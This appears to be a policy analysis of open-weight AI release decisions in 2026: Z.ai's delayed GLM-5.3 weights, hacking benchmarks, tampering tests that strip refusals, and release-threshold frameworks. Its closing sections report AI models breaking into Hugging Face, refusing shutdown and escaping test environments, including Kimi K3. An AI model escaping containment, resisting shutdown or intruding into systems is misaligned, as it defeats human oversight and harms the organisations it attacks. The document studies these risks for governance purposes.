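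The argument works when attackers would lose almost nothing if the developer withheld the model. This requires a model with public weights that is already comparable in the dangerous field itself, since two models that are equally good at programming may differ greatly in virology. The existing model also has to be about as easy to run and retrain. A new model with the same test scores adds risk if it runs on a laptop while the old one needs a data centre.

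A fair comparison puts both models through the same harmful training. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, so the rival open models may be more dangerous than their scores indicate. The comparison therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's added risk, erring on the side of caution. A developer that compared its own model, with safeguards intact, to a rival's model with safeguards removed would understate its model's added risk.

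The availability of similar closed models is a less convincing argument that a release adds little risk, because their providers can still filter requests and close accounts. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model removes those obstacles, so it adds risk even though the abilities are not new.

Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that developers accept any release that scores no more than four points above the best public model on a test of dangerous biology. The best public model scores 42, and anything above 60 would be intolerable. Five releases, each adding four points, produce this sequence:

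42 → 46 → 50 → 54 → 58 → 62

The fifth release passes the limit, although its developer can truthfully claim to have added only four points. If each release adds *d* points to a starting score of *b*, the score after *n* releases is *b* + *nd*, which exceeds any fixed limit once *n* is large enough.

Steps of this size are realistic. The retrained gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 in the SecureBio tests, and some of OpenAI's other results had margins of error several points wide. Each developer in turn could easily dismiss a real increase as noise.

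The *International AI Safety Report* compares this gradual build-up of risk to a frog in slowly heated water. It concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. Although the marginal-risk argument supported their own release, Wallace and colleagues similarly write that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could otherwise reach high or critical risk levels without any single large jump.

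Özcan and colleagues would allow an open release only when the developer can show that it is sufficiently safe. They want government-backed AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds and test methods, so that developers would not choose the baseline for their own releases.

A fixed limit does not fully settle whether to release a model when an equally dangerous one is already public. Releasing the second model is easiest to defend if it is no more capable than the first, even after harmful training, and no easier to use. Even a slightly more capable model should not be exempt from the limit, because it would further raise a baseline that is already too high.

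## The staged release of GLM-5.3 and other decisions to hold back weights in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Z.ai published the weights of two flagship models. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after the first customers got the model. Two months later, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model had become much better at attacking software. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds.

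### GLM-5.2 and the assessments that followed

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, according to the news site TensorFeed, and planned to release the API and the weights the following week. The weights came out on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. The research firm SemiAnalysis found the same date on the model's Hugging Face page.

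The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It ran its own evaluations on GLM-5.2 and a series of American and Chinese models, then compared them on a common scale. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cyber tasks, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which put it about four months behind.

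On 17 July, the same day as CAISI's summary, the UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which similarly estimated that these models lag the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months. The upper end is consistent with the result of the institute's simulated attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. The lag is roughly the time defenders have between the first hosted model with a given ability and the first open-weight model with it, whose copies nobody can monitor or switch off.

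SaferAI, a non-profit, tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (research that could help make either medicines or weapons). GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2's performance on the tasks was only a few months behind that of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

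CAISI's assessment of the safeguards was slightly more favorable. GLM-5.2 helped with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run the weights themselves can circumvent even robust safeguards. For a model with public weights, the capability results therefore stay relevant longer than the safeguard results.

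The lack of refusals also helped at least one defender. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models interfered with the work.

All these assessments came too late to influence the release of GLM-5.2. But before Z.ai released its next model, two governments had publicly described GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the frontier in hacking.

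### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

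The warning rested on benchmark scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm that they are real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack. The scores below are from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, and those for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 also appear in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, which notes that nobody had independently verified the results:

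| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 is Anthropic's restricted model. The card lists its scores under Fable 5, the version with cyber safeguards.

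GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding flaws than Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, so its release would add little to attackers' ability to find flaws, which defenders also need to do. But GLM-5.3 was much better at exploiting flaws, so the argument that its release would add little marginal risk fails for building attacks.

GLM-5.3's lead on ExploitGym may be partly due to how Z.ai measured time. Z.ai calculated the two-hour and six-hour limits from each model's usual output speed, taken as 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. If the faster model could write more within its limit, speed explains some of the difference. The analysis *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, interprets Z.ai's footnote on the limits as giving both models an equal amount of text. GLM-5.3 was also well ahead on ExploitBench, which limits the number of steps instead of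 the time.

Some observers thought the alarm was exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it about 20 times on average. But ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and GLM-5.3's score was roughly halfway between those of K3 and Mythos 5. K3's result is therefore weak evidence of how often GLM-5.3 would achieve the most severe outcome.

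OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view on 17 August and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although its own agents had just shown what such skills could do to Hugging Face.

Z.ai calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. But according to Axios, Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI writes that the designers intended the model to be skilled at finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew beyond what they had aimed for. A company that trains a model to hack can decide beforehand what level of ability would require keeping the weights private.

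GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so anyone with Z.ai's methods and resources could in principle have raised the model's ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Few could have done so in practice, since Z.ai needed more training environments than its staff could build and used AI agents to make them. Still, tests of GLM-5.2 as released could not have revealed that further training would more than double its score within two months of release.

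### Who could use GLM-5.3, and when

Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, write that vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and finally it published the weights. The process seems to have been less gradual than that, because the launch documents quoted by SemiAnalysis list the API, the coding subscription and Z.ai's programming tool, ZCode, as the initial ways to use the model. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, had scored the model by 18 August, four days after launch. The API was therefore probably open on launch day, and it was open by 18 August unless Artificial Analysis had special access.

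The partners must then have tested the model before the launch or while ordinary customers were already using it. They may have had more access than those customers. CNA reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A copy of the application form on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites organisations from the broad fields of AI, cybersecurity, research and technology.

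Sources also differ on when the weights became public. Z.ai had promised them two weeks after launch, on 28 August. On 18 August, noze found no GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face or ModelScope, and it later reported that they were published on 25 August, three days early. The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai created the repository on 25 August at 06:42 UTC, but a developer can create a repository privately and open it later. About sixteen hours after the repository was created, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) still gave Friday, 28 August, as the expected release date. Public access therefore more likely began on 28 August.

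| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | GLM-5.2 opens to subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and promises weights in two weeks |
| 18 August | Artificial Analysis has scored GLM-5.3; the weights are still private |
| 25 August | Z.ai creates the repository for the weights |
| 28 August | Announced, and likelier, date of public release |
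| 2 September | noze counts 94,403 downloads |

If the earlier date is right, the public phase of testing lasted eleven days instead of fourteen.

The delay also applied only to the flagship. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai had released the weights of a smaller, 320-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence while the flagship's were still due. Z.ai had previously offered Flash for anonymous testing under the name Ox Alpha. By 2 September, Flash had almost five times as many downloads as the flagship. The cyber scores that Z.ai cited as its reason for caution were the flagship's, and they don't measure the risk from Flash.

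Two weeks is a short head start for defenders, because it may be long enough to write a patch but is rarely long enough for everyone to install it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, arguing against the release of dangerous capabilities in general, told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. At launch, Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model. It also claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. These efforts can reduce the harm from a release if maintainers fix the flaws before attackers find them.

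### Whether Z.ai published the model it had tested

Z.ai said it would use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Filters and monitoring on its own servers would leave the weights unchanged, but additional refusal training would change them. The published model would then differ from the one that produced the scores of 14 August, and Z.ai would need to test it again.

The cyber scores on the *GLM-5.3* card are identical to those announced two weeks earlier. A new run on changed weights would normally give at least slightly different numbers. The match doesn't show whether Z.ai published the same weights or changed them and kept the old results.

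One user's complaint may be a sign of stricter refusal training. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, GrizzlyBear5678 objects that the downloaded model takes safety too far and sometimes makes work impossible. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single user, and the model could have been just as restrictive on 14 August.

Z.ai's card describes the coding and hacking tests in unusual detail, including the number of tasks, the software used and the steps taken to stop the model from cheating. It has no results on refusals and no test of the model after further training. OpenAI had published such a test for gpt-oss a year earlier.

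Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations and release preparations. They cite Z.ai's statement of 14 August, which predates the weights by at least eleven days, so it can document the plan but not how the evaluations turned out. Some of the writers work at Z.ai and may know the results first-hand, but they report none.

### A judgement about one model

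Z.ai's announcement, as Axios and CNA report it, gives the scores that worried the company but no threshold for withholding weights. Z.ai had no published safety framework in June that could have set one. The decision seems to have been a judgement about one model, made when the company saw unexpected results.

The timing suggests the same conclusion. Z.ai announced on the first day roughly when it would release the weights. If a test result could have stopped the release, the company should have said what that result was, or left the date open. It made the release conditional on completing the assessments, which is easier than requiring the model to pass them. It then released the weights on schedule or slightly early.

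Z.ai may have had an internal limit that GLM-5.3 stayed below. The company could also have extended the delay if its partners had found something alarming. Neither possibility would help an outsider predict what Z.ai will do with its next model. If that model scored 75% on ExploitBench, close to Mythos 5's score, Z.ai could wait two weeks again, wait six months or keep the weights private, and each choice would be consistent with what it did in August.

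Z.ai began with the sort of controls that the Shanghai framework calls for in the yellow zone, then dropped them. The framework would allow this if Z.ai's assessment had moved the model to the green zone, including for copies that others had retrained. Z.ai has not said which zone the published scores fall in. If the model was still in the yellow zone, the staged release only delayed its availability without those controls.

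OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting arrangement, requiring organisations to register to use their strongest cyber models. Z.ai argued that such tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few closed providers. This is a serious argument because many of these teams maintain widely used software. Vetted access could serve many of them without public weights, though some would have to trust a foreign company with their code.

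Even so, the delay had some value. Z.ai treated opening the API and publishing the weights as separate decisions, which the industry commitments it had signed do not clearly require. The delay also gave outsiders a chance to object before the release, and they did. GLM-5.2's hosted-only period had lasted three days, and there was no comparable public debate about whether to release its weights.

### Moonshot's limits on cyber offence

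Moonshot is the other Chinese developer with a reported restriction on hacking. Concordia AI's 29 October brief carried the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense", which doesn't specify whether Moonshot filters requests on its own service, has trained the model to refuse them, or has changed its plans for future weights.

Only a change to Moonshot's plans for releasing future weights would be a decision to hold back weights. A filter would protect only Moonshot's hosted service, and attackers could probably remove refusal training from any weights the company published later. None of these measures would affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

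K3 seems a weaker candidate for withholding than GLM-5.3 because it never achieved full code execution in the joint American and British test. A successor could be a stronger candidate, since Z.ai more than doubled its exploitation score by training an existing base model further, and Moonshot may be able to do the same with K3.

### Commercial reasons for holding back

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies host it, often at a lower price, so even a short delay gives the developer a period without that competition. While Z.ai was the only source of GLM-5.3, it charged $18 to $168 a month for its coding subscription and $4.40 per million output tokens for API access. The delay cost Z.ai little and may have earned it money, so it is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety, though it does not show that the safety explanation was a pretext. A long delay, or one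 that lost Z.ai customers, would be stronger evidence.

The staged release also had publicity value, because warning that a model is nearly too dangerous to release advertises how good it is. Z.ai also had reason to look careful abroad. Its models were gaining users there, and Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models.

The licences show commercial motives more plainly. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that leading Chinese developers have made their licences more restrictive, while Google and Meta have moved to more permissive terms. Kimi K3's licence requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell access to the model or fine-tune it for customers. The licence for MiniMax's M3 requires one from companies above a certain revenue and prohibits some uses. These developers still publish the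 weights, but they try to keep a share of the hosting business that would otherwise go to other companies.

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai replaced the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 with one that adds a condition. A company that hosts or fine-tunes models for others, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a "security review" by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review.

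The clause applies according to company size, although it reads like a safety measure. Amazon or Microsoft would need a review despite having large security teams, while a small host that does not check its customers would not. The clause would also not apply to a criminal who runs the weights privately, even if he respected licences, because he is not offering a service to others. It may well give Z.ai some influence over how large cloud providers, which have many users, protect the model. However, it is poorly suited to keeping hacking tools from attackers, and a commercial purpose better explains the $10 billion figure. Brand and Lambert add that the English text does not define "affiliates", which creates uncertainty for companies near the limit.

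Alibaba, by contrast, moved from closed to open weights for its largest models. Its flagship Qwen3-max was closed, according to Liu and colleagues' January 2026 list of tested models. By early September, Brand and Lambert report with some surprise, Alibaba had started publishing its largest models, including a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. That model also has a custom licence, and they found it weaker than others of its size. If Alibaba had closed Qwen3-max because of dangerous capabilities, one would expect it to explain why a later and larger model was safe to publish. A change of commercial strategy is the simpler explanation, although Alibaba's reasons are not established.

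A model's size or position at the top of a company's range is therefore a poor guide to why its weights are private. A company may withhold a flagship's weights to earn money from the model and release the next flagship's weights to gain users, without basing either decision on a test for dangerous capability.

### State controls and the October export rules

No Chinese state rule seems to explain the two-week delay of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai presented as its own decision. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of AI in hacking or biology. President Xi Jinping has endorsed open weights while stressing human control over AI.

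The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but reportedly does not cover open-source ones so far. CAISI and the UK AISI can both test a Chinese model once its weights are public, but neither can stop its developer from publishing it.

By the end of October, China had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's 29 October brief described them in its headline as "not the end of open weight". This suggests that Chinese developers can still publish weights, although the headline does not rule out that some models or kinds of technology now need permission.

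Export controls could affect open weights more than almost any other rule. Weights posted on a public website are available in every country, so a government that counted publication as an export could require a licence for each release. It could then block a release by refusing the licence, a power it doesn't have under the voluntary frameworks and commitments.

Export controls protect a country's technology and strategic position. Officials might hold back a harmless model because it contains valuable know-how, and approve a dangerous one because they want foreign developers to depend on Chinese AI. The controls would serve as a safety rule only if permission depended on what the model can do in the wrong hands, including after further training. Publishing weights also makes them available to criminals inside China as well as abroad, and there is no obvious reason for export controls to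 address the domestic risk.

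## The November 2026 framework written for open-weight models

The open-weight framework appeared less than three months after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues write in it that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. This slightly overstates the gap, because Meta already tests a model more strictly for open release than for hosted use. But the AIIA commitments assume open-sourcing, and the zones of the Shanghai framework refer only to deployment. Tse and colleagues give each zone its own rule for publishing weights.

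### Why the Shanghai framework needed a companion

Many procedures in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Tse and colleagues looked for substitutes that work without this control:

| Control that the developer loses | Substitute in the open-weight framework |
|---|---|
| Deciding who may use the model | Staged or gated access before the weights are public; afterwards, identity checks by the platforms that distribute them |
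| Watching how people use it | Users' feedback, checks on altered copies that people post publicly, and signs of abuse on similar hosted models |
| Filtering requests and answers | Filtered training data and safety training that is hard to remove |
| Rolling back a release | More demanding tests before release |
| Governing use through internal committees | Similar governance at companies that adapt, host or build on the model |

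Several of these substitutes are weak, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so safety depends mostly on the decision whether to publish the weights. They say methods for monitoring released models are underdeveloped. A developer can embed a watermark or fingerprint in the weights to help trace altered copies, but these signals are harder to preserve when people can change the model. Filters that users install with the model may prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers, but anyone with the weights can switch them off.

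Openness also creates risks that have little to do with refusals. A company that hosts a model can label all its output, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the label out, which makes AI-written propaganda harder to detect and trace.

If many applications rely on the same few open models, an error in one model can also cause failures in all the applications that use it at about the same time.

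### Reasons for a lower threshold

The open-weight framework keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but calls for a different margin of safety. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as crossing a threshold for malicious use "at a lower level of (as-released) capability" than a hosted model. They argue for this using the three dimensions of E-T-C analysis and a fourth of their own, societal resilience.

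The provider of a hosted model largely controls its deployment environment, but a downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project, under any country's laws. Nobody can guarantee safeguards in those settings, so a lower test score should trigger action for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

The range of possible threat sources also grows. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor:

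- Ordinary users leave the weights as they are and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers fine-tune or edit the model with public tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model, build agents around it and optimise the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

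A hosted service can turn some of these people away, but publishing the weights gives all of them access. Ordinary users in the lower tiers can also download a copy that a professional team in a higher tier has already altered. How long the safeguards last therefore depends on the most capable actor who wants to remove them and is willing to share the result.

The tiers also help show how much a safety test covers. NIST tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with jailbreak prompts, the method of an ordinary user. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss came much closer to the top tier.

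Tse and colleagues want developers to use the top tier when they measure enabling capability. Developers can judge a hosted model as it normally runs, with its instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they should measure what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues call necessary before release. Auditors would need full access to the model's weights and internal states. The tests should also cover other changes, such as compressing the model, merging it with another, or planting a hidden trigger.

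A better attacker may get further than the testers did in a simulated attack of this kind. Tse and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say such attacks provide "tighter upper bounds" on what people could do with the weights. Developers need a margin even above the result of a tampering test.

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and software teams can use AI to find attacks earlier. People who have learned to check facts are harder to manipulate. These defences reduce the damage a model can do without changing the model itself.

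Tse and colleagues add that open weights can improve resilience, because defenders can adapt a model to their own systems without depending on a remote provider. Whether this lowers overall risk depends on how quickly defences spread compared with how quickly models improve and attackers obtain them.

Developers should judge all four dimensions together. In symbols, a model crosses the threshold when

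exposure from E, T and C > harm that R can absorb

The open-weight framework provides no units for measuring either side of this comparison. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and explicitly reject a separate test for each dimension.

### A worked example

A model can be safe enough to host but not to publish. Suppose a developer measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100, with the yellow line at 50. A new model scores 38 with its safeguards in place. The developer's engineers then act as attackers by removing the model's refusals and training it on hacking exercises, and its score rises to 57.

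The developer may offer the model as a hosted service because the version that customers use is well below the line. This assumes that customers cannot fine-tune the hosted model into the stronger version. For an open release, the model is in the yellow zone, and the developer must not publish the weights immediately because anyone who downloads them could repeat the training.

Training added 19 points. An open-weight model crosses the line if

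score as released + gain from tampering > 50

With a gain of 19 points, the limit for the released version is 50 − 19 = 31. The threshold for open weights is lower in this sense, although the line stays at 50. The developer knows the gain only after doing the training, and another model might gain 5 points or 30, so it would be unsafe to reuse the figure from an earlier release.

The arguments from environment and threat source justify more caution even for a model that gains nothing from tampering, because more people can use it without supervision. Suppose the developer lowers the yellow line from 50 to 45 for this reason. A second model, which scores 30 as released and 47 after further training, would then be yellow instead of green.

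Tse and colleagues do not separate these two adjustments or quantify either. One developer might make both, while another might test a retrained copy against the original threshold and consider that cautious enough. The two developers would reach opposite decisions about the second model, and each could claim to have followed the open-weight framework.

### What each zone allows

The zone determines how the developer may release the weights:

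| Zone | Rule | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, "broadly acceptable" | Full open-weight release | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Publishes the weights, with baseline safety practices, documentation and monitoring through available feedback channels |
| Yellow, "tolerable" | Restricted and/or staged release | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Chooses a form of release such as gradual release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, gated access for specific uses, or an API while it evaluates weight release |
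| Red, "unacceptable" | Suspension of release | The model crosses a red line in any of the listed domains | Suspends or postpones release pending re-evaluation |

The condition for the green zone is the biggest change from Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 ratings, which describe models as their developers released them. A model that is harmless only because it refuses dangerous requests no longer qualifies if someone could retrain it to be dangerous. Developers therefore have to tamper with a frontier model to know whether it is green.

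Tse and colleagues say that the decision for models in the yellow zone is often which release channel to use rather than whether to release, because restricted channels keep much of the value of openness. The rule clearly forbids releasing a yellow-zone model's weights to everyone on the first day.

Tse and colleagues do not specify what has to change before a developer using a staged release moves from the last restricted step to public weights. Waiting does not make a model less capable, so the hypothetical model that scored 57 after tampering would still score 57 a month later. The developer could try to make its safeguards more durable, but refusal training has failed nearly every serious tampering test.

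Publishing the same weights later would therefore have to be justified mainly by changes outside the model. Defenders may have used the delay to repair vulnerable software, or another company may have published an equally strong model. The wait for such changes could range from two weeks to two years, depending on the developer. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as their example of staged access but do not state which zone it was in or what finding justified the final step.

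The red-zone rule is firmer. It suspends "release", so it clearly covers publishing weights, which a ban on deployment might not. But the suspension lasts only until a re-evaluation. Retesting unchanged weights should show about the same capability, so the developer would have to retrain the model or show that society can now absorb more risk.

### Scrutiny by distance from the closed frontier

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues describe three levels:

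| Capability compared with the closed frontier | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above it | The most intensive evaluation before release, an audit by a third party, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation, with self-governance by the community and industry |

This avoids expensive tests on models that could hardly do serious harm. But it leaves out the common case of strong open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which are a few months behind the frontier. These models are hardly "well below" the frontier, but they aren't at parity with it either.

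The standard also changes as the frontier advances. If a developer finishes a model that matches the best closed one, then waits while American companies release a much stronger one, the developer's model falls further below the frontier and may qualify for lighter scrutiny, although it is as dangerous as before. The top level also calls for continuous monitoring, which Tse and colleagues consider especially difficult once people have downloaded the weights.

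DeepSeek has chosen different reference points. In December 2026, it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an article by a Chinese technology news site, describes. The policy compares each new model with both the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier:

| Level | Capability | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may host the model and publish its weights |
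| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, and records this internally |

L2 covers the models that Tse and colleagues leave between "well below" and parity. L3 is stricter than their yellow-zone rule, because the weights stay private unless DeepSeek makes the case for releasing them. This is a considerable change from June, when the Future of Life Institute had found no published safety framework at DeepSeek.

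IT之家 does not explain whether the policy's test "without guardrails" involves further training or only switching off the filters. L1 compares a model with its competitors regardless of how dangerous they are, so if the strongest open-weight model could already help someone build a weapon, DeepSeek could publish another almost as capable. The records for L3 are internal, so outsiders would not see the evidence for the most consequential releases.

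### When a developer has to test again

A safety result can become outdated before release. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in:

- the training data;
- the training that follows the initial, general phase;
- the model's architecture;
- its use of tools and its abilities as an agent;
- the release mode.

The last item matters most for open-weight releases because, unlike the AIIA's testing clause, it makes clear that a company cannot rely only on its tests of a hosted model when it later publishes the weights. The second item would apply to a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by further training an existing base model.

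All five triggers are changes that the developer makes. A new attack method or a cheaper way to retrain large models can raise the risk just as much, even if the developer does nothing. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether capability trends have shifted the appropriate release threshold. They do not specify whether it should rise or fall. Many small increases in capability might call for a lower threshold, but a developer could also argue for a higher one because similar abilities are already widespread.

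### If a released model turns out to be red

Someone may find a dangerous use for a model months after its developer rated it green. Tse and colleagues accept that the developer cannot reverse the release, and say that mitigation must then shift to "ecosystem-level responses". They do not list these responses in the rule, but their other recommendations suggest what can still be done.

Platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope could check the identity of people who download the model. Researchers can sometimes infer which base model an altered copy comes from, which would help platforms find unlabelled versions. Providers of similar hosted models could share the patterns of abuse they see, so that defenders know what to expect from people running the weights privately. DNA suppliers could tighten their checks if the danger were biological.

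The developer could also withhold the next model and publish a safer replacement, but people who want the dangerous abilities have no reason to switch. These measures may make misuse slower or easier to detect, but they cannot restore the control the developer had before release, so a red rating after release is mainly a warning to other people.

### Thresholds without numbers

A release rule can work without a numerical threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies' policies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Its criteria allow a qualitative risk tolerance if the company clearly states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. For example, a company might promise never to publish weights that would let an amateur carry out a particular kind of attack.

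The Shanghai framework's red lines are specific to each domain, so they may meet that standard, but the extra margin for open weights does not. Tse and colleagues give developers good reasons to set a lower threshold but don't say how much lower, either as a number or in words. An outsider could not easily show that a developer's margin was too small.

There is a case for judging the four dimensions holistically, because they affect one another and a fixed score would soon be out of date as tests and attack methods improved. A score that suits hacking also wouldn't apply to biology. But a developer could make a holistic judgement and still publish it as a specific limit before testing the model. Without such a limit, the company can decide how much risk is acceptable after it has seen the result and knows what a delay would cost.

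Resilience makes this problem worse. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability can be above or below the threshold "depending on the resilience of the receiving society", but published weights can reach many societies at once. A rich country with well-staffed security teams may be able to withstand a new hacking tool that could do more harm in a poorer country where hospitals still run old software. Tse and colleagues do not specify whether developers should judge resilience by the average country, their home country or the most vulnerable one.

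AI companies are also poorly placed to measure a whole society's defences, and experts disagree about who benefits from open weights. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A developer who sides with Delangue could release a model that Papadatos would withhold, even if they agreed on its test results.

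Developers can also reach a more permissive decision by considering marginal risk. Tse and colleagues write that a release adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. They include closed models in the comparison, even though hosting a model allows more control over it. If a rival's open-weight model reached 56 after tampering, the invented model, at 57, would add only one point. It is unclear whether its developer could then treat the model as green or would still have to follow the yellow-zone rule.

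Tse and colleagues expect that "different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model", depending on their risk tolerance, ecosystem and release method. This is realistic, but it limits what the thresholds can achieve. Özcan and colleagues also proposed release tiers based on demonstrated safety and context, but they would not have let developers set the thresholds.

### Why loss of control is missing

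A model that crosses the red line for loss of control has to stay private, like one that crosses the line for hacking. But Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of risk identification, the stage where they explain how openness changes each danger. They say there is no substantial evidence that open weights make either worse than closed release does, and promise to add them if such evidence appears.

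Their reason is partly convincing. Any model, downloadable or not, can develop a tendency to deceive testers. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, not copies that somebody had altered.

There is still reason to expect a difference, because public weights make self-replication easier, nobody can shut down every copy of a model that misbehaves, and retraining may change the model's behaviour in ways the original developer never tested.

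Chinese officials take the danger seriously. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, cites reports of models that refused to shut down and of others that escaped test environments and broke into real systems. In the Bloomberg report *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson write that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AISI but did not try to attack other companies' websites. K3 is an open-weight model, but the incident does not show that publishing its weights made the behaviour more likely.

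The omission affects the threshold as well as the list of risks. Tse and colleagues frame their rule about a lower level of capability around malicious use, so a developer planning to publish weights has clear grounds to be stricter about hacking, but no similar instruction for a model that might copy itself or resist being switched off. For such a model, the developer has to rely on the general Shanghai framework, which assumes a degree of control that the developer loses by publishing the weights.

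### What comes from TC260

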